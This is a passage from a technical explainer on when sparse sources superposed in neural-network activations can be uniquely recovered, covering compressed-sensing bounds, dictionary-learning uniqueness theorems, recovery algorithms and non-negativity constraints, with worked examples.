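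If the true code has k active sources, any other code that produces the same activations equals the true code plus a nonzero vector v with Av = 0. Adding v lowers the ℓ1 norm by at most the sum of |vᵢ| over the active sources and raises it by the sum over the inactive ones. The true code therefore has the smallest ℓ1 norm, and the method recovers it, if the absolute values of any k entries of every such v sum to less than half of ‖v‖₁.

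Coherence can guarantee this. Since aᵢ·Av = 0, each entry of v equals minus the sum of the other entries, weighted by their columns' overlaps with aᵢ. So

|vᵢ| ≤ μ(‖v‖₁ − |vᵢ|), which gives |vᵢ| ≤ ‖v‖₁ μ/(1 + μ)

Any k entries then make up at most kμ/(1 + μ) of the total. This bound is below one half exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, which is the same condition as for uniqueness.

In the three-column example, v is a multiple of (1, 1, −√2). No single entry holds half of the total absolute value, so ℓ1 minimisation recovers every one-source code. But the first two entries together hold 59%, so it never returns the correct code for a French text about another dog when both sources are positive. Whatever the strengths of those sources, replacing part of both with the bulldog source lowers the norm.

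The RIP also gives a guarantee when there is noise. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites the classical condition δ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 at order 2k, under which the error of ℓ1 recovery stays proportional to the noise. This condition is stricter than the δ < 1 that suffices for an ideal search, but it allows the use of an efficient algorithm.

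### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the code one source at a time. The residual is the part of the activation not yet explained, so it starts as all of x.

1. Compute the inner product of every column with the residual.
2. Add the source with the largest absolute value to the support.
3. Refit the values of all sources in the support by least squares.
4. Subtract the fit from x to get a new residual, and stop if it is small enough.

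The refitting makes the residual orthogonal to all columns chosen so far, so the algorithm never picks the same one twice.

Consider four dimensions and eight sources. Columns a₁ to a₄ are the coordinate axes, and the others are a₅ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, a₆ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, a₇ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and a₈ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. The true code has s₁ = 3 and s₅ = 1.

| Step | Residual | Best column | Runner-up | Code after refitting |
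|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | a₁ (3.5) | a₅ (2.5) | s₁ = 3.5 |
| 2 | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | a₅ (0.75) | a₂, a₃, a₄ (0.5) | s₁ = 3, s₅ = 1 |

The first step overestimates source 1 because source 5 overlaps with it, and the refit corrects the error.

Bruckstein and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers every code with k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. If the strongest source has value s₁, the inner product of its column with x has magnitude at least |s₁|(1 − (k − 1)μ), whereas the magnitude for an inactive column is at most |s₁|kμ. The condition makes the first bound larger than the second, so the algorithm picks an active source. The same argument applies to each later residual.

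This is a worst-case guarantee. In the example, μ = 0.5, so the theorem covers only one-source codes, but the algorithm recovered a two-source code. It could not recover every two-source code, because a₁ + a₂ = a₅ + a₆, so the activation (1, 1, 0, 0) has two equally sparse codes. Bruckstein and colleagues also mention cases outside the guarantee in which the algorithm returns a dense code although a very sparse one exists.

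### How many dimensions are enough

Random matrices escape the pessimism of coherence. For any one set of 2k columns, the probability that a random matrix distorts lengths too much shrinks exponentially as d grows. The logarithm of the number of such sets is roughly proportional to k ln(n/k), so a number of dimensions proportional to this covers all of them at once:

d ≈ C·k·ln(n/k)

The constant C depends on the kind of matrix and on how much distortion is acceptable. Many papers write O(k log(n/k)) and leave C out. For example, Klindt and colleagues plot the limits for several real embedding sizes without it.

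With a million sources and 100 active, k ln(n/k) is 100 × ln(10,000), or 921. A layer therefore needs about 920 dimensions if C = 1 and about 1,840 if C = 2, a value Barin Pacela and colleagues consider typical. They tested this value by giving an iterative ℓ1 solver the true matrix in simulations with 50 to 200 sources, 3 to 10 of them active. Recovery jumped to near-perfect at about the dimension that C = 2 predicts. With up to 10,000 sources, 10 of them active, the mean correlation coefficient stayed at 0.95 or above.

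Solving the formula for k gives the largest number of active sources that a layer could support if it held a million sources in random directions:

| Dimensions | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 81 | 37 |
| 2,304 | 281 | 128 |
| 4,096 | 545 | 246 |

The number of dimensions required depends much less on the total number of sources than on the number active at once. If 920 dimensions are required at C = 1, ten times as many sources would raise the requirement to about 1,150, while twice as many active sources would raise it to about 1,700.

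For 4,096 dimensions and ten million sources, Barin Pacela and colleagues put the limit at about 185 active sources, which corresponds to C ≈ 2 in the logarithmic formula, and conclude that no procedure can guarantee unique recovery beyond it. This conclusion is too strong for noise-free activations, because a Gaussian matrix of this width has unique codes up to 2,048 active sources. The logarithmic formula applies to noise-tolerant recovery by an efficient algorithm.

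### Linear encoding and linear readability

All of these methods are nonlinear, because which columns they use depends on the activation. A linear readout instead applies one fixed vector bᵢ to every activation:

bᵢ·x = sᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ sⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other active sources and is pure interference. With source values between −1 and 1, k active sources can add up to k times the largest overlap. To keep the error below ε on every input, it is enough that each overlap stays below ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions have overlaps of up to about √(ln n/d), so this requires a d of order k² ln n.

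*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that no choice of readout vectors does much better. If the readouts work, the n × n table of products bᵢ·aⱼ is close to the identity matrix, but its rank cannot exceed d. When d is too small, some readout must have a sizeable overlap with at least 2k other sources. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, and an input that activates those k sources produces an error above the tolerance. The resulting lower bound is proportional to

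(k²/ln k)·ln(n/k)

which for a million sources with 100 active gives 20,000 dimensions if the constant is 1. This is the source of the figure of 20,000 that Barin Pacela and colleagues set against 920.

The figure is only a rough guide, because the theorem does not give the constant and requires a tolerance above √(5k³/n). That bound is 2.2 here, more than the largest possible source value, so the theorem places no useful limit on this case. A second version, for sources that are either on or off, is stated for all k below √n and therefore covers this case, but its constant is also unknown. That version also shows that adding an offset and a ReLU to the readout does not help. Both operations preserve order, so if the result separates active from inactive inputs, the linear readout already did.

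A source can therefore be linearly encoded (x = As exactly) without being linearly readable. A nonlinear method can recover all the sources over a wide range of widths where a linear one cannot.

The k² growth comes from demanding success on every combination of active sources, including the most unfortunate. Vompa fixes the combination, draws the directions at random, and asks only for a high probability of success. Without noise, it is then enough that

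d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/p)

where p is the permitted probability of failure. This grows in proportion to k, but the factor in front is large. For a million sources, 100 active, an error below 0.5 and p = 1%, the bound is about 15,300 dimensions, still far above what the nonlinear methods need.

In a typical case, a million sources share 4,096 dimensions, and 100 of them are active with value 1. If each source is read out along its own direction, the interference on each readout has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 then detects nearly all the active sources and wrongly flags only 0.07% of the inactive ones, but that 0.07% amounts to about 690 false alarms, against 100 true detections. A linear probe can therefore be accurate for one concept even when a linear map fails to list everything that is active.

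A readout vector need not point in the same direction as the source it recovers. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives an example where all source directions share a large common component, so any two have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The readout vectors share a different component, nearly perpendicular to the first, and each has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with its own source direction. Linear recovery still works, although it may require many more dimensions. From the coherence of A alone, one might expect recovery to be impossible with more than one active source.

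### Random matrices and trained networks

The favourable bounds apply to random matrices, but training does not choose directions at random. Vompa cites evidence that sources which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This similarity reduces the spark's protection against noise, making it harder to tell which of two related concepts is present. Shi and colleagues note that a matrix can be suitable without being random, so a trained network's matrix might still qualify, but it must be checked before a guarantee can be applied to it.

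The number of active sources, k, is just as uncertain. Barin Pacela and colleagues say that it is unclear in advance what k to expect, and it may vary from one activation to the next. At C = 2, a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million sources would be well within the bound if a typical token activated 50 of them, but well outside it if a typical token activated 500.

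## Using sparsity when the mixing matrix is unknown

In a real network, both the mixing matrix A and the codes are unknown, so dictionary learning has to estimate them together. Sparsity helps because it gives the activations a recognisable geometric structure. If at most k of the n sources are active at once, every activation lies in a subspace spanned by k columns of A. There are C(n, k) such subspaces, one for each choice of k sources, and several of them intersect along each source direction.

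### Three sources in pairs

Suppose there are three neurons and three sources, "is written in French", "mentions a dog" and "asks a question", and exactly two sources are active in every text. The columns of the true mixing matrix are a₁ = (1, 1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 1) and a₃ = (1, 0, 1).

| Active sources | Example code | Activation | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, dog | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 3, 1) | x₂ = x₁ + x₃ |
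| Dog, question | (0, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 3) | x₃ = x₁ + x₂ |
| French, question | (1, 0, 2) | (3, 1, 2) | x₁ = x₂ + x₃ |

Someone who saw only the activations would notice that in each one, some neuron equals the sum of the other two, so the activations lie on three planes, one for each neuron that can be the sum. The first and third planes both contain the French direction. Combining their equations gives x₃ = 0 and x₁ = x₂, which is the line through (1, 1, 0). The other two pairs of planes give a₂ and a₃ in the same way. The activations therefore determine the sources except for their order, sign and scale.

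We have to infer the planes from a finite number of activations, and three per plane may not be enough. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) gives an example. An activation's length does not matter here, so we can draw each activation as a point on paper and each plane as a line. The three planes are then the sides of a triangle whose corners are the source directions. We can draw a second triangle whose extended sides cross those of the first at nine points, three on every line. Nine activations at these points fit two different dictionaries equally well, one for each triangle. The example refutes a 2005 theorem that would have guaranteed uniqueness, although random activations almost never line up this way.

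Nine activations always suffice if four lie on one side, three on another and two on the last, with none at a corner. Any other line crosses the first side in at most one point, so three other lines could cover at most three of its four activations. Every solution must therefore include the first side. One of the two remaining lines must be the second side, because otherwise they could cover at most two of its three activations. The last two activations then determine the third side.

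### Sources that always occur together

Suppose instead that "French" and "dog" occur only together, and "question" occurs only alone. The activations then fill one plane and one line. The line gives a₃, but the plane does not determine a₁ and a₂, even with more data of the same kind. Their sum and difference, (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1), fit the data just as well, with source values (s₁ + s₂)/2 and (s₁ − s₂)/2.

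Trouble also arises when only one of the two sources depends on the other. Suppose every text that mentions Paris also counts as mentioning France, but some texts mention France alone. Write a_F and a_P for the two directions and s_F and s_P for the source values. For any number c,

s_F a_F + s_P a_P = (s_F − c·s_P) a_F + s_P (a_P + c·a_F)

so the direction for Paris can absorb any amount of the direction for France without making any code less sparse. If both sources are simply on or off, c = 1 changes the code for a text about Paris from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The new code is sparser than the true one, but it no longer records that the text mentions France.

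*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives the condition that rules this out, called the singleton intersection property. It requires that the supports containing a given source have no other source in common. The three pairs in the first example have this property. Paris violates it because every support that contains Paris also contains France. The same construction works for any source that violates the property, so the property is necessary for uniqueness.

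### Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem

The general theorem comes from Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, which appeared in a journal in 2015. They show how to choose

N = k·C(n, k)²

sparse codes such that, for every matrix A with spark greater than 2k, the activations have only one explanation. Any other matrix with n columns that reproduces them with k-sparse codes must equal A up to the order and scale of its columns, and its codes must match too. The competing matrix does not have to satisfy the spark condition itself. The theorem therefore applies to any algorithm that reproduces the data exactly with sufficiently sparse codes.

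The proof is easiest to follow for ten sources taken two at a time. This gives 45 possible pairs, and the theorem uses 90 activations for each pair, or 4,050 in total.

1. Take the 90 activations from one true pair. A competing solution must distribute them among its own 45 pairs, so at least two of them end up in the same pair.
2. The codes are in general position, so these two activations span the whole plane of the true pair. They also lie in the competing pair's plane, so the two planes are identical.
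3. This holds for all 45 pairs, so both solutions have the same planes. Intersecting the planes gives the individual columns.

For larger k, the last step intersects k-dimensional subspaces to get (k − 1)-dimensional ones, and repeats this until it reaches lines. The spark condition ensures that two subspaces intersect only in the span of the sources they have in common. Without it, as with four sources in three dimensions, the planes spanned by sources {1, 2} and {3, 4} intersect in a line that need not be the direction of any source.

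Hillar and Sommer also show that fewer activations suffice when the codes are random. For any fixed matrix that meets the spark condition, k + 1 random codes for each support are enough with probability one, which makes (k + 1)·C(n, k) activations in total. If the supports are random too, they give a count of (k + 1)·C(n, k)/β, where β is the permitted probability of failure.

| Codes | 10 sources, 2 active | 100 sources, 10 active |
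|---|---|---|
| Specially chosen, valid for every suitable matrix | 4,050 | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| k + 1 random codes per support | 135 | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Random supports, β = 1% | 13,500 | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |

The last row is very conservative. For ten sources in pairs, about 600 random activations would include at least three from every pair with 99% probability. But even the middle row is impractical for larger problems. A count of 1.9 × 10¹⁴ is about 12,000 times the 16 billion tokens used for the most heavily trained Gemma Scope autoencoders. With a million sources and 100 active, there are about 10⁴⁴² possible supports, so no data set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. These counts are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with less data.

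One such experiment shows that learned directions can look meaningless even when the codes are correct. Researchers used a random matrix to compress 16 × 16 image patches to half their size, then learned a dictionary from the compressed data, and its columns looked like noise. But when they correlated the learned codes with the original patches, they recovered the striped, localised patterns that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed images. A similar approach suits neural networks, where a direction is just a list of neuron values and researchers interpret a source by looking at the inputs that activate it.

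### Fewer supports, noise and extra columns

By the theorem of Garfinkle and Hillar, the data can contain only some of the possible supports, as long as these have the singleton intersection property and include every source equally often. For example, if the n sources are arranged in a circle, the n runs of k neighbouring sources form such a collection. Fewer supports are enough if k = √n. With 100 sources in a 10 × 10 grid, each row and each column can be a support. Every source is then the only one shared by its row and its column, so these 20 supports are enough, out of 1.7 × 10¹³ possible supports of size 10.

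The number of activations also falls compared with Hillar and Sommer's theorem, but it can still be enormous. The circular design needs

N = n(k − 1)·C(n, k) + n

which is 460 for ten sources in pairs but still 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for 100 sources with ten active. C(n, k) remains in the formula because a competing solution might use any support, even if the true codes use only a few. If the competing codes are also limited to a modest number of supports, a modest amount of data is enough. In simulations with small collections of supports, the probability of success approached one at a small fraction of the guaranteed count. Nobody knows how many activations are strictly necessary.

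Restricting the supports also relaxes the requirement on A. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six sources in five dimensions, where a₁ to a₅ are the coordinate axes and a₆ = a₁ + a₃ + a₅. The spark is 4, which is too small for k = 2. All six columns can still be identified when the supports are pairs of neighbours on a circle, but the codes cannot, because a₆ − a₅ and a₁ + a₃ are the same activation. Nelson and colleagues propose a related restriction for sparse autoencoders, enforcing the restricted isometry property only on the codes that the autoencoder produces.

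The theorem also covers noise. If a competing solution reproduces every noise-free activation As to within ε, and ε is small enough, each true column has a counterpart within C₁ε after reordering and rescaling. The error in the codes is roughly proportional to ε if the spark condition also holds. When only one source is active at a time, the error in its column is at most ε divided by the source's value, so a source seen only at strength 0.1 can have a column error of up to 10ε. With more active sources, C₁ also depends on the angles between subspaces, because when two planes cross at a very small angle, tilting one slightly can move their line of intersection a long way.

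Researchers also have to guess the number of sources. Suppose the learned dictionary has n′ columns, more than the true n, and each source belongs to r of the observed supports. The theorem then guarantees recovery of at least

n − (r − 1)(n′ − n)

true columns, provided that n′(r − 1) < nr. With 100 sources and a dictionary of 110 columns, this is 90 for the grid, where r = 2, but only 10 for the circle, where r = 10. A dictionary twice the true size gets no guarantee from either design. Sparse autoencoders can easily be that far off, since the true number of sources in a language model is unknown.

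### No more sources than dimensions

The counts fall dramatically if the columns of A are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d. Cohen and Gillis show that the solution is then unique if, for each source, there are at least

⌊n(n − 2)/(n − k)⌋ + 1

activations in which that source is inactive, and any n − 1 of these are linearly independent. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

Their proof generalises the argument about the triangle. Activations without source j lie in a hyperplane, the subspace spanned by the other n − 1 columns. Suppose this is not one of the n hyperplanes of a competing solution. Each of those n hyperplanes can then contain at most n − 2 of these activations, because n − 1 independent ones would force the two hyperplanes to coincide. If we count each activation once for every hyperplane that contains it, the total is at most n(n − 2). But each activation also has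 at least n − k inactive sources in the competing solution, so it lies in at least n − k of the hyperplanes. With more than n(n − 2)/(n − k) activations, such a competing solution is therefore impossible.

For 100 sources with ten active, the formula requires 109 activations in which any given source is inactive. Each activation counts for the 90 sources inactive in it, so the smallest total compatible with the condition is 122, compared with Hillar and Sommer's 3 × 10²⁷. Reaching it would require very evenly spread supports. In general, the total is of order n³/(n − k)², which grows as n when a fixed share of the sources is inactive and as n³ when only one source is inactive at a time. The cubic growth is unavoidable, since Cohen and Gillis construct n³ − 2n² activations with two different solutions for that case. They leave noise and overcomplete dictionaries to future work, so the result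 does not apply to superposition with more sources than dimensions.

For random codes, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, prove that a number of activations proportional to n log n is enough when A is square and invertible. They assume that sources switch on independently with the same small probability, and that their values are symmetric around zero. When only a few sources are active at a time, no method can succeed with fewer activations, because each source has to appear at least once. By the coupon collector's problem, the number of activations this takes grows as n log n.

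The argument concerns how often one source is active across all activations, rather than how many sources are active in one activation. Suppose there are 1,000 activations and each source is active in 10% of them. A readout w·x that isolates one source is non-zero on about 100 activations, whereas a readout that mixes two sources is non-zero on about 190. The sparsest readouts are therefore the sources. This works only without superposition, because otherwise no linear readout isolates a source on every input.

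### Finding the solution

A unique solution may still be hard to find, because dictionary learning is non-convex. If A and s reproduce an activation, so do −A and −s. In a convex problem, the midpoint between two best solutions would be just as good, but here the midpoint sets both the matrix and the code to zero. The usual algorithms alternate between updating the codes with A fixed and updating A with the codes fixed. They can stop at a local minimum, where no small change improves the fit even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Earlier work had shown that the true solution is a local minimum under certain random models, but Spielman and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that an efficient algorithm will reach it.

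Their own algorithm, ER-SpUD, avoids the problem in the square case by searching for sparse readouts:

1. Choose an activation, or the sum of two, and call it r.
2. Find the vector w that minimises the sum of |w·x| over all activations, subject to w·r = 1. The constraint rules out w = 0 and makes this a linear programme.
3. Repeat with other choices of r, then keep the n sparsest readouts that are linearly independent. These are the sources.
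4. Compute A from the sources and the activations by least squares.

Spielman and colleagues prove that this works with high probability if at most order √n sources are active and there are at least order n² log² n activations. For 4,096 sources, with all constants set to 1, these limits are 64 active sources and 1.2 billion activations. Uniqueness requires only about 34,000 activations. *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) modifies the algorithm so that it needs only order n log n activations, the same order that uniqueness requires. The sparsity limit is harder to relax, because with high probability the original algorithm recovers none of the sources once more than order √(n log n) are active.

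More general results exist for the complete case. *BLISS* (2026) describes recent work that proves identifiability through constrained volume minimisation, under geometric conditions on the codes. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), global results this general require new formulations of the problem. The paper cites conditions for local optimality in more standard formulations.

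For overcomplete dictionaries, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that identifies which activations share a source before it knows any of the directions. The inner product of two activations is

x·x′ = Σ sᵢs′ⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum runs over the active sources of both. If they have no source in common, every overlap aᵢ·aⱼ is small and so, most likely, is the sum. A large inner product therefore indicates a shared source. The algorithm links such pairs of activations and finds overlapping clusters, one for each source. Within a cluster, the activations vary most along the direction of the shared source, which gives a first estimate of the column. A further stage refines the estimates.

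The guarantee requires every overlap between columns to be at most μ/√d, and the number of active sources to be at most about √d/(μ log d). For a million columns in d = 4,096 dimensions, μ is at least 1 by the Welch bound. If μ and the unknown constant are 1, the limit is about eight active sources, compared with about 246 for a known random matrix at C = 2. With constants again set to 1, the algorithm would also need about 2 × 10¹¹ activations, and its running time grows with the square of the number of activations.

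The sources' non-zero values must also average zero, which excludes sources that are never negative, and their magnitudes must stay above a fixed minimum. Related concepts may occur together more often than chance, but only by a bounded factor, which is a weaker condition than the independence that ICA needs. Arora and colleagues also prove a version that has fewer conditions on the values but allows fewer active sources at once. They mention later work that allows many more active sources but takes longer than polynomial time.

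These are worst-case guarantees, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that alternating algorithms often work in practice, but such algorithms can also fail when the conditions look favourable. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 sources in 80 dimensions with five active. The columns learned by an ordinary sparse autoencoder had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with the true ones. A variant that trains its features in a fixed order reached 0.81, with less than a third of the reconstruction error, so the ordinary autoencoder had not found the best solution.

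### Sparse recovery from a classifier

All the results for overcomplete dictionaries assume conditions on A that training could violate. Zhou and Klindt show that a classifier's task can guarantee that A satisfies the spark condition. Recall that at a global minimum of the loss, the activation is x = As + ν(s) with WA = B, where W contains the readouts and B determines how the labels depend on the sources. Suppose that the labels depend on the sources only through n′ measurements A₀s, so that B = VA₀ for some matrix V, and that B has rank n′. By their Theorem 4.4, if d ≥ n′, the sources are k-sparse and spark(A₀) > 2k, then spark(A) > 2k.

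The proof compares the null spaces of A and A₀, which are the sets of vectors they map to zero. If Av = 0, then VA₀v = Bv = WAv = 0. V has full column rank because B has rank n′, so A₀v = 0. The null space of A₀ therefore contains that of A. Both matrices have rank n′, so their null spaces have the same dimension and are equal. The spark depends only on the null space, so A and A₀ have the same spark.

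The condition for exact recovery by ℓ1 minimisation also depends only on the null space, so A satisfies it whenever A₀ does. Robustness to noise may not carry over, because the theorem allows A = TA₀ for any T that loses no information, and such a T can make two well-separated directions nearly parallel. Before unmixing, researchers can remove ν(s) by projecting the activation onto the space spanned by the readout vectors. It remains an assumption that the labels of a real task depend on sparse sources through a matrix with a large spark.

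Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem with 16 sources, eight dimensions and 64 classes. One, two or three sources were active at a time, with random supports and positive values, and the encoder was a linear map trained directly on the sources. As the loss approached its minimum, the null space of the learned matrix came to match that of A₀. They then tried to recover the sources from the activations in three ways, with ten random seeds each:

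| Method | Information used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso (sparse regression with an ℓ1 penalty) | The learned matrix A | Near-perfect for one to three active sources |
| Ordinary linear regression | True sources for training | About 50% of the variance |
| Dictionary learning | Activations only | MCC of about 0.86 with one active source, lower with two or three |

The linear readout explains only about half of the variance because a linear map cannot recover 16 sources from eight dimensions. The Lasso result confirms that the activations contain enough information to recover all 16 sources once A is known.

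The case with one active source should have been easy for dictionary learning. Every activation is then a positive multiple of a single column of the mixing matrix, so the data lie on 16 rays. One noise-free activation per source would reveal the whole matrix, and the training set had 5,000 activations. The MCC of 0.86 is roughly what would result if the algorithm recovered 14 of the 16 sources perfectly and missed the other two. Neither insufficient data nor a non-unique solution can explain this shortfall, so it probably comes from the ℓ1 penalty or local minima. Zhou and Klindt present the experiment as an explanation of why sparse autoencoders work, but it is much stronger evidence that a recoverable solution exists than that an unsupervised algorithm can find it.

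## Non-negativity, concept probabilities and other constraints

Sparsity limits how many sources are active at once. Researchers can also restrict the values sources take, the energy a code uses, or how sources change from one input to the next. The simplest restriction is that sources cannot be negative, which suits concepts that are either absent or present to some degree.

### The cone of non-negative mixtures

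If the sources are non-negative, every activation lies in a cone, the set of all sums of the columns of A with non-negative weights. For two neurons and two sources, this cone is a wedge with edges along a₁ and a₂. Non-negativity requires only that the wedge contain all the activations, and any wider wedge contains them too. For example,

s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ = s₁(a₁ − 0.5a₂) + (s₂ + 0.5s₁)a₂

The new sources, s₁ and s₂ + 0.5s₁, are never negative, but the second one mixes "mentions a dog" with "is written in French".

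Choosing the narrowest wedge removes this freedom, but it gives the true sources only if the data reach the edges of the true wedge. Suppose every French text also mentioned a dog at least half as strongly. Then s₂ − 0.5s₁ would never be negative, and a narrower wedge with edges a₁ + 0.5a₂ and a₂ would fit all the data. A French text without a dog would rule out this narrower wedge because it lies outside it, on the true edge a₁.

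With three sources, a slice through the cone is a triangle with one source at each corner. Inputs with a single active source lie at the corners, but the data can determine the triangle without them. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) cites a 2003 result by Donoho and Stodden on non-negative matrix factorisation, where A is also non-negative. The factorisation is identifiable if the data surround an "ice-cream cone", which appears in the slice as a circle inside the triangle.

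This picture is much less useful under superposition. In the earlier three-column example, the French bulldog direction (1, 1)/√2 lies inside the wedge between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it doesn't appear as an edge. Non-negative combinations of three directions 120 degrees apart cover the whole plane, so their cone excludes nothing. When there are more sources than dimensions, recovering them therefore requires sparsity or another assumption in addition to non-negativity.

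### Bounded sources

An upper limit on the sources can replace the search for the narrowest cone. Bozkurt, Pehlevan and Erdogan (2022), in *Biologically-Plausible Determinant Maximization Neural Networks for Blind Separation of Correlated Sources*, assume that the sources stay within a known region and spread out well inside it. Their criterion keeps the outputs u = Wx within the same region and maximises the determinant of R_u, the average of uuᵀ. Writing M = WA, so that u = Ms, gives

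det R_u = (det M)² det R_s

Since the sources fix R_s, the criterion maximises |det M|, the factor by which M enlarges volumes. If the sources fill their region, M cannot enlarge it without pushing some outputs outside the region. The best M therefore maps the region onto itself. For two sources between −1 and 1, the region is a square, and the only linear maps that preserve it swap the sources or flip their signs. If the region were a disc, the criterion could not recover the sources, because every rotation preserves a disc.

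The sources need not fill the region completely, as long as they are "sufficiently scattered". What this demands of the data depends on the region:

| Region | Restriction | Inputs at its corners |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Each source lies between −1 and 1 | All sources at full strength |
| ℓ1 ball | Absolute values sum to at most 1 | One source at full strength, the rest zero |
| Simplex | Non-negative values sum to 1 | One source only, such as a pixel of pure grass |

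The box is a poor model for concepts, since no text expresses thousands of them at full strength. The ℓ1 ball is more plausible.

The criterion also works for correlated sources, because correlation changes only the constant det R_s. This avoids the problem that whitening causes for "is written in French" and "mentions Paris". However, Bozkurt and colleagues require at least as many dimensions as sources, and they guarantee perfect separation only for mixtures without noise.

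### Tight scattering

Minimising energy is another way to select one of the non-negative solutions. Dorrell and colleagues study an autoencoder whose hidden values u must be non-negative and must allow perfect reconstruction:

minimise the average of ‖u‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)
subject to u = W_in x + b_in, x = W_out u + b_out, u ≥ 0

The sources may be negative, since the offset b_in can keep the hidden values non-negative. If a hidden unit follows a source with mean zero, the smallest offset that does this is the distance from zero to the source's minimum. The unit's average squared value is then the source's variance plus its squared minimum.

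This cost can favour either separate or mixed sources. Take two orthonormal columns, for which rotating the hidden units leaves the weight penalty unchanged, and let four source vectors be equally common:

| Source vectors | Energy, one unit per source | Energy, units rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

In the first case, rotation makes the minima more extreme, so separate sources have a lower loss. In the second case, it makes them less extreme, so a mixture has a lower loss. The second case is sparser, so sparsity does not always help this method.

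The tight scattering theorem generalises the comparison. Let G = AᵀA, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the sources, and let mⱼ be the minimum of source j after centring, with its sign chosen so that the minimum is no farther from zero than the maximum. Define

F = λDGD − λG⁻¹ − Σ

where D is diagonal with Dⱼⱼ² = (Σⱼⱼ + mⱼ² + λ(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)/(λGⱼⱼ). The vectors v with vᵀF⁻¹v = 1 form an ellipsoid. The diagonal entries of F simplify to mⱼ², so the ellipsoid extends exactly as far as each source's minimum. Correlations between sources and overlaps between columns tilt it.

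Dorrell and colleagues prove that the optimal autoencoder separates the sources if and only if the convex hull of the centred source vectors contains this ellipsoid and touches its boundary only along the source axes. Each hidden unit then depends on at most one source, and every source has at least one unit. In the table, the ellipsoid is a circle of radius 1. The square formed by the first four vectors contains it, but the diamond formed by the second four does not.

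According to Dorrell and colleagues, earlier conditions for related factorisations were sufficient or necessary, but not both. Their theorem shows exactly when this method fails, including when A causes the failure. If two columns of A overlap, the weight penalty pushes the hidden units to overlap too. This can mix sources that would otherwise separate, or separate sources that would otherwise mix.

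The theorem requires the mixing matrix to have linearly independent columns, so it does not cover superposition. Its proof also starts by assuming more hidden units than data points, although a solution that needs only a few units stays optimal when there are fewer units than data points. The theorem's scattering condition depends on the unknown sources and mixing matrix, so researchers cannot check it directly on a real network. Checking such conditions is also often NP-hard.

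A second theorem connects non-negativity to the similarities between codes, which rotation does not change. Dorrell and colleagues show that if non-negative codes are scattered widely enough, any rotation that does more than reorder the sources makes some value negative. The similarities therefore determine the codes up to the order of the sources.

### One neuron per concept

Non-negativity and low energy might also lead a network to separate its concepts during training, so that its neurons need no unmixing. Zhou and Klindt prove this for one kind of classification task in their Theorem 4.3. Their model first draws a class y, then draws each source i independently from an exponential distribution with mean rᵢ(y). All classes are equally common, and the product of the means is the same for each class. There are as many neurons as sources, the labels depend on all the sources, and activations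 are non-negative.

The network must minimise the classification loss. Among the solutions that do so and have the same average within-class variance C, the theorem selects the one with the smallest average squared activation. The proof has four steps:

1. With as many neurons as independent combinations of sources that matter for the labels, the part of the activation that the readout ignores disappears. So x = As, with A invertible.
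2. Any source can be active while the others are close to zero. As activations are never negative, A has no negative entries.
3. The average squared activation is the within-class variance plus the squared class means. An exponential variable's mean equals its standard deviation, so the total is 2C plus terms proportional to A_ji A_jk for every pair of sources i and k in the same neuron j.
4. None of these terms is negative, so the minimum is 2C, and it requires that no neuron respond to two sources. Since A is invertible, each neuron then encodes one source and each source has one neuron.

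When two sources have mean 1 in every class and each has its own neuron with weight 1, C is 2 and the energy is 4. If each neuron instead gives weight 0.8 to one source and 0.6 to the other, C is still 2 but the energy rises to 5.92.

Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem in the experiment mentioned earlier with five sources and five neurons, using 100 classes. With a ReLU output, training approached one source per neuron, but slowly. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made this faster and more reliable. The results after up to a million updates were:

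| Weight decay | Runs reaching an MCC of 0.9 | Median final MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 |

These results do not isolate the mechanism in the proof, because weight decay penalises weights and the penalty in the theorem is on activations. At a weight decay of 0.03, even a linear output, which can be negative, reached an MCC of 0.968, so non-negative activations were not essential in this setting. Non-negative sources were essential, because flipping the sign of each source with probability 0.1 reduced the MCC to 0.770, and with probability 0.5 to 0.049. A correlation of 0.5 between sources within a class did little harm (MCC 0.968).

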